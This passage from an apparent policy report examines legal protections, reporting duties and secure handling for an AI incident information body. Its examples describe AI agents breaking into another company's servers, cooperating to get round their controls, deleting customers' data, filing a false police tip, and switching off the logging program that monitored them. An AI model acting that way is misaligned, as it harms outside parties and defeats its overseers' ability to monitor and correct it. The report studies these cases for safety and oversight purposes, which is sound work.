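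Once DHS has an indicator, it automatically relays it to six other parts of the government, including the Justice Department and the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. These agencies must withhold it from public-records requests and may not use it to regulate a company's *lawful* activities. They may use it to help write cybersecurity rules, to prevent death or serious economic harm, and to prosecute certain crimes. Those crimes include offences under the main American anti-hacking law, which a prosecutor would probably consider first if a company's model had broken into somebody's server. The company might have a good defence, because that law mostly punishes intentional acts, but the 2015 Act would not keep the report from the prosecutor.

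The protection from lawsuits is also narrow. Under the U.S. Code, nobody may sue a private company *for sharing* an indicator. But if a developer's model has damaged a hospital's computers, the hospital can still sue over the damage, and the Act doesn't stop its lawyers from asking for the report.

The antitrust exemption lets companies exchange indicators and help one another investigate threats. It doesn't cover prices, customer lists or "future competitive planning". If a developer warned a rival about a dangerous capability and mentioned that it was delaying a release, the exemption wouldn't cover the information about the delay, and it might not cover much of the warning either.

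The Act gives federal agencies no power to make their warnings to a company conditional on what it sends them. A private body has more freedom to set such conditions, which could reward contributors and discourage free-riding.

### Whether a model's own misconduct counts

The 2015 Act's definitions don't require a human attacker, although Congress wrote it with human attackers in mind. The U.S. Code defines a "cybersecurity threat" as an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or its data. An AI agent can take such an action without anyone intending it. Guidance from DHS and the Justice Department excludes authorised activity, so whether an agent's action counts as a threat depends largely on what the developer allowed the agent to do.

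No court appears to have ruled on the question. The table gives the most natural reading for six kinds of event.

| Event | Is it covered? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face | Yes | They exploited security flaws and downloaded private code |
| OpenAI's agents cooperate to get round their controls inside the company's test environment | Probably | They found ways to defeat a security control, although the system was OpenAI's own |
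| Anthropic's model sends a false tip to the Philadelphia police | Doubtful | It used a public form, but the tip arguably harmed the integrity of police data |
| A jailbreak makes a model reveal a customer's files | Yes | It threatens the confidentiality of data |
| A jailbreak makes a model explain how to grow a pathogen | Probably not | The danger is to people, and no computer system is under attack |
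| A chatbot encourages a user's delusions | No | No computer system is under attack |

Even for the break-in at Hugging Face, the Act covers only information *necessary* to describe or identify the threat. Other developers might learn most from how OpenAI missed the early warnings. But that information isn't necessary to describe the software flaw, so a report that included it might be only partly protected.

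A law for an AI information body should therefore have its own definition of protected information. The definition could cover any information that helps explain an AI incident or near miss, including the decisions people made, whether or not anyone attacked a computer.

### A law that keeps expiring

Congress set the 2015 Act to last about ten years, and it expired on 30 September 2025, just before a government shutdown. In November Congress revived it, but only until 30 January 2026. EconoTimes reports that a law of 2 September 2026 moved the expiry date to 11 December. In *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve under House*, Matishak (2026) counts a handful of lapses in two years.

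Hardly anyone objects to the Act's main provisions. The Trump administration has repeatedly asked for a renewal of several years, and industry groups want the protections to last until 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). But Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the Act, insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

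On 8 December 2026 the House introduced a bill to fund the government until 19 March and extend the Act again. Congress had not yet passed it, so the Act was still due to expire on 11 December. Paul will lose the chair when Democrats take control of the Senate next year, which may make a longer renewal easier.

After a lapse, the U.S. Code still protects anything a company shared before the expiry date, but lawyers become cautious about new reports. Few companies would spend a year negotiating a sharing agreement, as the Frontier Model Forum's members did, if its legal basis might disappear after three months. A law for an AI body should have no expiry date, or one many years away, and should permanently protect reports made before any lapse.

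### Meetings behind closed doors

The 2015 Act works best for documents and data, but companies also need to talk with officials. From 2006 to 2025, operators of power grids, pipelines and other infrastructure did so through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). The Federal Advisory Committee Act normally requires groups that advise the government to announce their meetings and open them to the public. CIPAC was exempt, so executives could describe their companies' weaknesses in private.

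DHS abolished CIPAC in March 2025, which froze many of these meetings, according to Cybersecurity Dive. *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026), from the Washington national security think tank FDD, reports that the oil and gas industry stopped giving the government its cyber working group's findings until DHS restored legal protections.

It is harder to say what legal protection the companies lost. A former DHS official told CyberScoop's *Sources* that CIPAC had shielded "one-to-many" conversations from liability, whereas the 2015 Act covers only those between one company and the government. The Act's text is broader than that, since it lets a company share an indicator with any number of others. But it protects only indicators and defensive measures, and a frank discussion soon goes beyond those. A remark to an FBI agent in a meeting also doesn't go through the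 DHS channel.

CIPAC's legal protection may have been weaker than executives believed. In CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, a former employee of the cybersecurity agency CISA explains that CIPAC relied on the exemption from the open-meetings law. That exemption did not protect its records from freedom-of-information requests, although many people thought it did. People can apparently trust a body because they misunderstand the law, at least until the protection is tested in court.

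DHS launched a successor in July 2026, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). It has councils for sectors, industries and regions, and cross-sector councils that could discuss threats from AI. FDD's brief says ANCHOR-CI preserves CIPAC's legal protections. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* objects that the founding notice omits protection from antitrust and regulatory exposure. These accounts seem to refer to different protections. ANCHOR-CI keeps the exemption from open-meeting rules, according to the notice as quoted in CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*, but it doesn't appear to offer a liability shield.

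ANCHOR-CI also gives officials more control. Industries used to choose their own representatives, but CISA's director now approves and can remove them. The notice leaves rules on ethics and record-keeping to later bylaws, according to HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI*. An AI developer would want to know who keeps the minutes before describing a near miss in such a meeting. Another DHS secretary could also abolish ANCHOR-CI as quickly as the last one abolished CIPAC.

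### How hospitals protect their safety analysis

American hospitals have the privilege that the 2015 Act lacks. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 hospital patients a year in the United States. Doctors were reluctant to write about their errors because a patient's lawyer could ask for the document. Congress responded with the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005.

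Suppose a nurse gives a patient ten times the correct dose of a drug and records the dose in the patient's chart. The hospital's safety team interviews the staff and finds that two drugs have nearly identical labels. It sends its analysis to a patient safety organisation, an outside group that the health department has listed for this purpose. The organisation can compare the case with similar ones from other hospitals and warn them about the labels.

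The analysis is "patient safety work product". With narrow exceptions, courts can't order the hospital to produce it, plaintiffs can't use it as evidence and regulators can't demand it. One exception lets a judge, after reading it in private, release it for a criminal trial if it contains important evidence of a crime and nobody can reasonably get that evidence elsewhere. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses identifiable work product faces a fine, which Congress originally set at up to $10,000 per violation. Health insurers and the agencies that license hospitals can't run a patient safety organisation.

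The chart has no such protection. The 2005 Act excludes medical records, bills and any other original record, as well as information that exists separately from the hospital's safety reporting system. A hospital can't make the chart secret by sending a copy to the safety organisation.

The privilege seemed strong at first. In 2012 an Illinois appeals court refused to give the state's regulator access to Walgreens' internal reports of medication errors. But state law also requires hospitals to keep or file some incident reports, and courts began to ask whether the privilege covered those.

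In *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), a case about a woman who died after spinal surgery, Kentucky's Supreme Court held that the federal privilege for patient safety records did not cover incident reports required by state law. Two years later, in *Baptist Health Richmond v. Clouse*, the same court softened the rule, holding that a hospital that had met its state reporting duties could keep the rest of its safety file privileged but could not use the file to avoid those duties. Florida's Supreme Court went further in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), holding that state-required records of harmful incidents were not privileged and that patients had a right to see them under the state's constitution.

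Federal guidance from 2016 took the same approach, excluding from protection documents that a hospital had prepared to meet an outside obligation. But in *In re BayCare Medical Group* (2024), a federal appeals court held that a document can be privileged even if the hospital also uses it for another purpose.

AI developers could run into the same difficulty as compulsory reporting spreads. A court may later treat any document that a state requires as an ordinary record, even if the developer also sent it to the information body. The easiest solution is for developers to write two documents from the start, a short factual notice for the regulator and a candid analysis for the body. The law should specify which document satisfies which duty, so that companies don't have to wait ten years for the courts to decide.

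More than half of general hospitals were working with a patient safety organisation by 2019, according to the health department's inspector general, and most of those said the feedback had helped prevent further harm. The hospitals were judging their own programmes, so this is only modest evidence that the privilege improves safety, but it does show that many hospitals will share their analysis under an imperfect privilege.

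### Whether protection buries the evidence

Patients' lawyers have long objected that a privilege lets hospitals hide their mistakes from the people they injured. In 2004, 81% of Florida's voters agreed, approving the constitutional amendment that later helped to decide the *Charles* case. The objection also applies to AI, where the developer usually holds nearly all the evidence and the victim may not know that an AI system was responsible.

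Supporters of the privilege answer that it protects the report but not the underlying facts. The Supreme Court drew a similar distinction in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), which held that a company can keep secret what its employees told its lawyers, but that the employees can't refuse to testify about a fact merely because they also told a lawyer. Congress used a similar rule in a 2022 law on cyber incidents. Nobody may use a company's report to CISA as evidence or demand it in a lawsuit. The same protection covers any document the company created for the "sole purpose" of preparing the report, but all its other records remain available.

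A hypothetical case shows how that rule might work for AI. A bookkeeping firm uses a developer's AI agent, which finds a password in an email and enters a medical supplier's server. Three minutes later an alarm goes off at the developer, but the engineer on duty dismisses it as false. An hour later, the agent has deleted three months of orders to free up space. The developer investigates and sends the information body an analysis, in which it explains that the alarm had gone off so often in the spring that managers told staff to ignore most of its warnings. The supplier sues the developer for $3 million.

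| Record | Can the supplier get it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's log | Yes | The system created it during normal operation |
| The alarm and the engineer's note dismissing it | Yes | They predate the analysis |
| The managers' email from the spring | Yes | It is an ordinary business record |
| The engineer's memory of that day | Yes, by questioning the engineer under oath | Telling the body about a fact doesn't make the fact secret |
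| A notice that state law requires | Probably | The developer wrote it to meet a separate duty |
| The analysis for the body | No | It is the protected report |
| Drafts and notes for the analysis | No | The developer wrote them only to prepare the report |

The supplier can prove that the agent broke in, that the developer had a warning and that managers had told staff to ignore such warnings. It may well win, but it doesn't get a document in which the developer has already set out the case against itself.

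That is a real loss for the supplier, and AI makes it worse. A patient's chart may run to a few hundred pages, but Anthropic's search for its own incidents covered hundreds of millions of transcripts. A small company that had a right to the facts but received that many logs without a guide could search for years and still miss the important lines.

But the supplier might not get the analysis even without the privilege. The developer could run its investigation through its lawyers to keep the results secret under the ordinary rules, or it could avoid writing anything down. Either way, the supplier would have only the logs, and other developers would learn nothing about the alarm. The privilege takes evidence from victims only when the company would otherwise have written a candid analysis that a court could obtain. That probably happens less often than critics fear, because companies' lawyers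 know the risk.

Suppose the developer shows its analysis to its own board, which then pays for a better alarm. The analysis no longer has a sole purpose, so under the 2022 wording the supplier might be able to get it. A cautious lawyer would therefore tell the developer to keep the analysis away from the people who could act on it. The law should instead protect any analysis that a company wrote *mainly* for the body and sent to it, even if the company also uses the analysis to fix the problem.

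Protection that broad needs conditions. The company should have to preserve its logs and tell the people it harmed what happened, when, and which records concern them. The medical supplier could then seek the logs without getting the analysis. If the parties disagree about whether a document is an analysis or an original record, the company should have to prove that it is an analysis to a judge who reads it in private. Employees should stay free to report wrongdoing to the authorities, as they are under the 2015 Act. A company that destroys its logs or hides the incident from its victims should lose the protection for its analysis.

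## Voluntary and compulsory reporting, and how silence is detected

Legal protection makes reporting safer but doesn't make it compulsory. A company whose model has hurt somebody may still keep quiet, so legislators have begun to require reports of the most serious events.

### What each kind of reporting brings in

Voluntary reporting works best for near misses. Suppose an engineer sees an agent copy a password it didn't need and then fail to use it because a firewall blocked the connection. The engineer can describe all of this to an information body, including the embarrassing detail that the firewall rule was left over from another project. Few legislators would think to require a report of such an event, and a lawyer would probably cut the detail about the firewall rule from a compulsory report.

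Voluntary reporting is weak because contributors choose what to send. In the reporting condition, the possible loss L is largest for the worst incidents, so the companies that have had those incidents have the most reason not to report. A body that relied on volunteers would learn much more about small failures at careful companies than about large failures at careless ones.

A duty to report brings in some of the large failures. It also helps honest managers, who can tell reluctant colleagues that the company has no choice. But lawyers will usually write as little as the law allows. Under California's frontier AI law, for example, a report must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's own internal use of the model. A developer could meet that duty with a single paragraph, and its rivals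 would learn almost nothing from it.

A company can also report an incident on time but leave out the worst part, so investigators may still need other evidence to find out what happened. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. American car safety rules required Cruise to report the crash within a day. It did, but its reports did not mention the dragging. California's motor vehicle department learned about the dragging from another agency and suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the crash. Cruise later paid $1.5 million to the car safety regulator and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report.

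Some of these weaknesses disappear when people who are required to report are also protected. In 2001 Denmark required air traffic controllers to report their mistakes, promised not to punish those who reported in time, and made it an offence to reveal their names. Reports rose from about 15 a year to 980 in the first year. The number of known cases in which aircraft came too close also rose, from about 15 to between 40 and 50, probably because controllers had not reported all of them before. Compulsory reporting can therefore produce a lot of information. But the Danish reporters were individuals who had made honest mistakes, and radar recorded many of those mistakes anyway. It would be much harder to defend a promise not to punish an AI company after its model has caused a death.

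### A duty for the worst events and a protected channel for the rest

A hybrid system requires reports of a short list of serious incidents and provides a separate, protected channel for everything else. American aviation has worked this way for decades. An airline must notify accident investigators immediately after a crash or certain serious failures, such as a fire in flight, while a pilot who misread a chart can report the mistake to NASA in confidence.

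Suppose an AI developer's agent tries to delete a customer's backups during a test and an access control stops it. The developer describes the attempt to the information body, which warns other developers that agents may mistake backups for unneeded files. A month later the same agent deletes a clinic's records, and a patient gets the wrong treatment. The developer now has to send the regulator a factual notice within the legal deadline. It can also send the information body a candid analysis of why the fix after the first event didn't work.

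The list of compulsory events should be short and factual. During a night-time incident, an engineer can recognise that "an agent gained access to another organisation's system without permission", but can't easily judge whether there is "a significant risk to society". GovAI would go further than this hybrid, Hoefer notes, by extending reporting regimes to near misses while finding ways to encourage candid early reports. A duty that covers near misses would catch more warnings but, like any very broad duty, would also risk a flood of reports.

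The two channels also have to be legally separate, which takes several rules:

- Telling the body about an event doesn't count as an admission that it was reportable, and it doesn't start the clock for a compulsory report. The clock starts when the company learns the facts.
- The regulator can't ask the body for reports, and the body can't volunteer them.
- A report to the body doesn't satisfy the duty. Otherwise a company could bury a serious incident in the confidential channel.
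- A compulsory notice doesn't give the regulator a right to the company's earlier reports to the body about similar events.

The first rule addresses the Frontier Model Forum's concern that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a legal duty. The duty would be useless without the third rule.

The hard case is a "near miss" that the body's staff recognise as a reportable incident. If they forward it to the regulator, contributors will stop trusting them, but if they do nothing, they are helping to hide it. The best compromise is probably for the staff to tell the company in writing that the event looks reportable and leave the company to report it. A company that had made an honest mistake could then file late without a penalty if it did so within, say, three days of the warning. The body would break confidence only if somebody's life were in immediate danger, and this exception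 would have to be in its charter from the start. Under this rule, the body will sometimes know that a company is breaking the law and keep quiet. Critics will reasonably dislike that, but without the protected channel nobody outside the company would have known.

### The duties in California, New York and the European Union

Three laws impose reporting duties on frontier developers. California's is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. New York's RAISE Act borrows much of California's wording and takes effect in January 2027. The EU's AI Act requires reports "without undue delay", and the deadlines are in a code of practice that developers can sign to show they comply with the Act.

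| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025; fines since August 2026 |
| Trigger | Death or injury after someone steals or alters a model's weights, or after loss of control of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer to escape controls | Closely follows California | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; under the code, also serious cybersecurity breaches |
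| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
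| Confidentiality | Exempt from the state's public-records law, but the office may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, state agencies and the federal government | Modelled on California's | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

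California's reporting threshold is high. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and loss of control is reportable only if somebody dies or is injured. This is why state officials could conclude that the break-in at Hugging Face fell below the threshold. A model's deception of its developer is reportable even if nobody is injured, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The EU's code is broader and would arguably have covered the break-in as a serious cybersecurity breach.

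All three deadlines run from the moment the developer learns of the incident, so a developer whose poor monitoring misses an incident is never late in reporting it. In the Philadelphia case, most of the delay came before Anthropic found the false tip, so even a 15-day deadline might not have made a difference. A better rule would add a minimum standard of monitoring, or treat a company as knowing about an incident once its own alarms had alerted its staff.

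The confidentiality clauses are also weaker than they look. As is usual, California's exemption does not protect reports from a court order or an investigation by another state agency. Before sharing a report, the Office of Emergency Services must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security, but it may still share it. In Europe, the AI Office both receives the reports and supervises the companies that send them. That is normal for a compulsory system, but the AI Office would be a poor place to send a candid account of a near miss.

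Nobody appears to have published a count of the reports received under any of these laws. California's first annual summary, with the reports anonymised and combined, is due from 1 January 2027. If it lists only one or two incidents, readers may be able to guess whose they were.

### The American federal measures of autumn 2026

The federal government has no comparable law for AI developers, and in autumn 2026 it moved from demanding reports to offering relief to those who report.

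On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed the false visa applications and other incidents, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm. The task force called this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*), but it named no enforcement mechanism. A task force's statement can't create a legal duty by itself, so a developer that ignored it would have broken no obvious law, although it might have lost government contracts or favour.

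The task force's leaders then warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, took on the job of building a system for developers to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

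The next day, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced agents. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, so the definition covers far more than California's. It would include the visa applications and OpenAI's agents cooperating to get round their controls. The document also has a separate category for near misses.

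The definition excludes actions caused by an attacker, for example by hiding instructions in a web page. Michael's system is meant to include jailbreaks, so the same event could belong in one federal channel and not the other. The agencies also left a common severity scale for future work and asked each company to set its own criteria for now, so two developers could give the same event very different scores.

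The last step in the practices is to tell the affected parties, the government and the public. Hoefer explains that the practices create channels for sharing incidents and near misses with all three agencies. A developer that wants the 2015 Act's protection from lawsuits should generally send its first report to CISA, which is part of the Department of Homeland Security.

The task force met on November 12 and discussed legal relief for infrastructure operators separately from reporting standards for AI developers, according to EconoTimes. It then advised federal agencies to give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith, and asked for clearer reporting requirements with less duplication.

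Accounts of the advice differ on who would benefit. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a newsletter from the think tank CSIS, describes it as relief for the victims, companies "affected by AI-driven cyberattacks". Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on a software company's website, describes it as limiting the liability of AI companies that report incidents. The first reading fits the November meeting better, and CSIS is the stronger source.

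A presidential memorandum followed on 7 December. It told agencies to immediately review their policies on vulnerabilities and incidents and to "encourage voluntary and proactive information sharing" (Geller, 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*). The relief could extend to incidents a company has no duty to disclose, but the company would still have to fix any flaws it reports (Stan, 2026, *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months*).

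The memorandum's wording seems to reach well beyond infrastructure. According to 정's Korean account, *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진* (2026), it covers individuals and companies that discover a flaw or incident and voluntarily report it to help with recovery or prevention. But the task force's chair, Jay Clayton, addressed it to the owners and operators of "critical infrastructure and other sectors", in a statement carried by The News International's *White House sends urgent message to private sector* (2026). Accounts also differ on the timing. Stan describes 12 months of encouragement, whereas 정 describes a 12-month deadline for agencies to prepare their measures. If 정 is right, a company that reports in January may be relying on protection its regulator hasn't written yet.

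| Measure | Whom it addresses | Legal force | Protection for a developer whose own model caused the incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| October demand | All AI companies | No stated penalty or enforcement mechanism | None |
| October practices | Companies that train or test advanced agents, and possibly those that deploy them | Voluntary | None, since guidance can't grant immunity |
| November advice | Mainly companies that suffer AI-driven attacks | Advice to agencies | Unclear |
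| December memorandum | People and companies that report voluntarily, with an emphasis on infrastructure | An instruction to agencies to review their rules | Possible, if an agency's new rules include it |

If the break-in at Hugging Face happened again, Hugging Face would have a good claim to the new relief, since it was the victim and reported voluntarily. OpenAI might not qualify, because the relief is for voluntary reports and the task force has said that reporting by developers isn't voluntary. To claim the relief, OpenAI's lawyers might have to argue that the White House's demand had no legal force.

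The memorandum also can't do everything the 2015 Act does. The News International describes it as a temporary fix in case Congress lets the Act expire. A president can tell federal agencies to treat a company leniently, but only a statute can protect it from lawsuits by customers, rivals or state attorneys general.

### Why a duty needs detection

A duty to report adds only one term to the reporting condition, dF, which is the chance of detection times the penalty for silence. A regulator usually sends nothing useful back, so B is close to zero and dF alone has to exceed the expected cost of reporting, which was $10.5 million in the earlier 5% example.

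| Penalty for silence (F) | Chance of detection needed (d) |
|---|---|
| $1 million, California's maximum for one violation | No chance is high enough |
| $24 million | 44% |
| $301 million, the same fine plus $300 million in lost business | 3.5% |
| $1.2 billion, the EU's maximum for a company with a turnover of $40 billion | 0.9% |

On these figures, California's fine would not change a purely selfish company's decision even if the state caught every violation. Developers below California's revenue threshold of $500 million must report but face no fine if they don't. The EU's maximum fine is large enough to change the decision, but regulators rarely impose the maximum. A fine of 2% of the maximum would be the $24 million in the second row, which would deter silence only if regulators caught at least 44% of silent companies, and few could.

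The third row is probably closest to what companies fear. Cruise's fines were trivial compared with the loss of its permits, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business at the end of 2024. Customers and licensing authorities can punish a cover-up much more heavily than the reporting law does, but only after someone discovers it.

Better detection also lowers p, the added risk from reporting. If the chance of exposure is 5% with a report and 4% without one, p is 1%, and the expected cost of reporting falls from $10.5 million to $2.5 million. A legislature choosing between a larger fine and better detection should usually choose detection.

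### Finding what companies leave out

**Other people's evidence** is the hardest for a company to control. Hugging Face had the address of an OpenAI server before OpenAI came forward, and in the Cruise case the pedestrian's injuries and the taxi's camera footage showed what the company's reports left out. AI companies should expect cloud providers, website operators and security firms to hold similar evidence. NIST, NSA and CISA ask developers to give affected outsiders a way to report incidents to the developer. The EU's code encourages developers to look for incidents in police reports, the press and social media. An information body should also take reports directly from outsiders, so that victims don't have to depend on the developer to pass their complaints on. Since a rival could send a false accusation, the body should ask for evidence, such as server logs, and hear the developer's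 side before it counts the case.

This route misses incidents that outsiders don't recognise, such as the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

Whistleblowers can reveal incidents that an organisation has hidden from outsiders. In 2008 a government inspector found that managers at an air traffic control centre near Dallas had deliberately misclassified 62 events, recording controllers' errors as pilots' mistakes or as non-events. A controller had reported the practice. Readers of the centre's official reports could not have spotted the problem, because the events had been reported but under false classifications.

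An incident is much more likely to be reported if many people know about it. If 20 employees know and each has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 33%. If the company's lawyers restrict the news to five people, the chance drops to 10%. But restricting the news also stops the company's engineers from learning from the incident, so honest companies have a reason to share it internally.

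SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against employees who warn the authorities about catastrophic dangers or violations of the law, and it requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. A contractor who labels data or an engineer on a sales team who saw something just as alarming would have to rely on other laws. The EU's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting tool for insiders in November 2025.

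**Preserved logs** let an investigator check an account of an incident afterwards. Hoefer notes that the federal practices call for tamper-resistant logs and a reconstruction of what the agents did. A developer can make tampering detectable by computing a fingerprint of each day's logs, a short string that changes if anyone alters a single character. Each day's fingerprint also includes the previous day's, and the developer sends the latest one to the information body. The body never sees the logs, which may contain customers' secrets. If the developer later deletes part of the logs, an auditor who recomputes the fingerprints will find that they no longer match those the body received.

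Fingerprints can't recover a deleted record, and they don't help if the developer never logged the event. Privacy law may also require the developer to delete customers' data. The developer should record who approved each deletion and why, so that an auditor can tell routine deletions from suspicious ones.

Audits can show how much a reporting system misses. In 2012 the US health department's inspector general compared a sample of hospital patients' records with the hospitals' own incident reports. The reports had captured only 14% of the cases in which care had harmed a patient. In 61% of all such cases, staff hadn't thought the event was something they should report, so most of the gap came from misunderstanding rather than concealment. A similar audit of AI developers might find more confusion than dishonesty, in which case a better definition of what to report would be the remedy.

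Auditors of AI logs can't rely on a random sample, because serious incidents are too rare. Suppose ten serious incidents are hidden in 481 million transcripts, the number Anthropic scanned in its own search. A random sample of a million has only a 2% chance of including even one. Auditors need to search for warning signs, such as stolen passwords or connections to unfamiliar servers, and they should choose the search terms themselves. They could also stage a few incidents to see whether the company's monitoring catches them and whether staff then report them. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that developers work with independent outside auditors, but following the recommendation is voluntary, and a company that hides incidents is unlikely to hire a thorough auditor.

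Comparing contributors can reveal missing reports without inspecting anybody's logs. Suppose several developers average six near misses per ten million agent runs, and another reports none in ten million runs. If its models and candour were typical, the chance of it reporting none would be about 0.25%. The developer may have unusually safe models, poor monitoring or something to hide. The count alone can't distinguish between these explanations, but it is a good reason to send an auditor. The comparison also avoids punishing candour, since suspicion falls on the company that reports least.

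The body can also estimate how many incidents nobody has reported, with a method biologists use to count fish. They catch some, mark them, release them and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose developers report 40 incidents in a year, outsiders report 30, and 12 appear on both lists. Developers have reported 12 of the outsiders' 30, or 40%. If they also report 40% of all incidents, their 40 reports imply a total of 100. The two lists contain 58 different incidents, so about 42 are missing from both.

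That estimate assumes the two lists are independent, but a dramatic incident is more likely to appear on both, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low. The method also can't count incidents that nobody could have noticed. It works only if the body can tell when two reports describe the same event, so its staff have to match reports before they remove the identifying details.

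The information body can match reports and publish an estimate of how many are missing, because neither exposes a contributor. Auditors who answer to the regulator and have no access to the body's files should search company logs, instead of the body's own staff. If its analysts also looked for violations, an engineer reporting a near miss would have to wonder whether the analyst was gathering information or looking for a violation.

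## Storing and analysing information without exposing it

Even if the law keeps a report out of court and the body's analysts never look for violations, a hacker may still steal the report, an employee may copy it, or a rival may work out whose model it describes. The body therefore needs safeguards at every stage of handling a report.

### One report's path through the body

Suppose that on 3 March an AI agent at a frontier developer is trying to speed up slow software. The agent decides that the program recording the agent's commands is part of the problem and switches it off. A routine check switches the program back on 11 minutes later. The agent seems to have done nothing harmful in between, so no law requires a report, but the company lets one of its engineers describe the event to the information body.

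The engineer's browser encrypts the report with a public key, which anyone can use to lock a message but not unlock it. The body keeps the unlocking key on a computer with no internet connection, so a hacker who takes over its web server can't read the reports stored there. The hacker could still alter the form to capture new reports, so large contributors should encrypt theirs with software they have checked themselves.

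A short reporting form is best. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, describe FLARE-AI, an open-source system with six required fields and an optional path of up to 30. People see only the questions relevant to their case. In the accompanying paper, *FLARE-AI* (2026), the team reports that the 12 existing systems it surveyed were hard to find, unclear about their scope and inconsistent in the information they collected. FLARE-AI is designed to send one report to every organisation the flaw affects, which helps an outside researcher who has found a jailbreak. But each extra recipient of a confidential near-miss report could leak it.

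The body's software then splits the report into an identity record, with the names and contact details, and an account of what happened. The two parts share a random case number, and different employees can open each one.

Next, an analyst with access to the identity record calls the company back on a number it registered when it joined. The call confirms that nobody forged the report and brings out details the engineer hadn't thought to mention. Here the analyst learns that the recorder's settings were in a folder the agent had permission to edit, which is probably the most useful fact in the case.

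The analyst also checks whether anyone else has reported the same event. NASA combines several reports of one aviation event into a single database record. It records a broad category for every report but analyses only some in detail. An AI body could do the same, which would leave it with less text to protect.

After that, the analyst removes identifying details in two rounds.

| The engineer's report | The analysts' copy | The warning to other developers |
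|---|---|---|
| Names of the company and engineer | Random case number | Left out |
| Model name and version | "A recent frontier model" | "An AI agent" |
| 3 March | "First quarter" | "Recently" |
| Name of the recording program and its folder | "A commercial logging program" | "A logging program" |
| 11 minutes | "Less than an hour" | Left out |
| The agent could edit the recorder's settings | Kept | Kept |
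| A routine check restored the recorder | Kept | Kept |

Other analysts now search the redacted copies and find two similar cases, in which one agent renamed a log file and another muted an alarm. In all three cases, the agent could change the settings of a tool meant to monitor it. The body warns developers to move those settings out of their agents' reach. If the analysts use AI for the search, they should run the model on the body's own computers, because using an outside model might send one developer's report to a rival's servers.

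Finally, the body sends the company a signed receipt and destroys the identity record. Deleting the file may leave copies in backups, so the body should encrypt each identity record with a separate key and destroy that key, which makes every copy unreadable.

After deletion, the body can't go back to the engineer with more questions if a similar event kills somebody next year, and it can't use the reports to compare how often each developer reports. It could keep a running total for each developer, but it should update the totals only every few months. If one developer's total rose on the day a new report arrived, anyone who could see both would know which developer the report came from.

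### Why the body should collect less

The body should log every time somebody opens, copies or prints a report, store the log where its own administrators can't alter it, and have somebody read it. If an analyst who normally opens ten reports a week opens 200 in one night, the software should block the account. A log can't show that somebody photographed a screen, so it mainly deters copying in bulk.

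Background checks on staff can reveal serious debts, criminal records or undisclosed links to a foreign government. They should be strictest for system administrators, who can often open every file even though they are not analysts. Edward Snowden was an administrator when he copied large numbers of secret NSA documents, and in 2013 the agency began to require two people for some administrator work. An information body could split its decryption key between two employees so that neither could open reports alone.

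A file of background checks is also valuable to spies. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen the background-check records of 21.5 million people from its personnel office. The body should have another agency do the checks, and should itself keep only the results.

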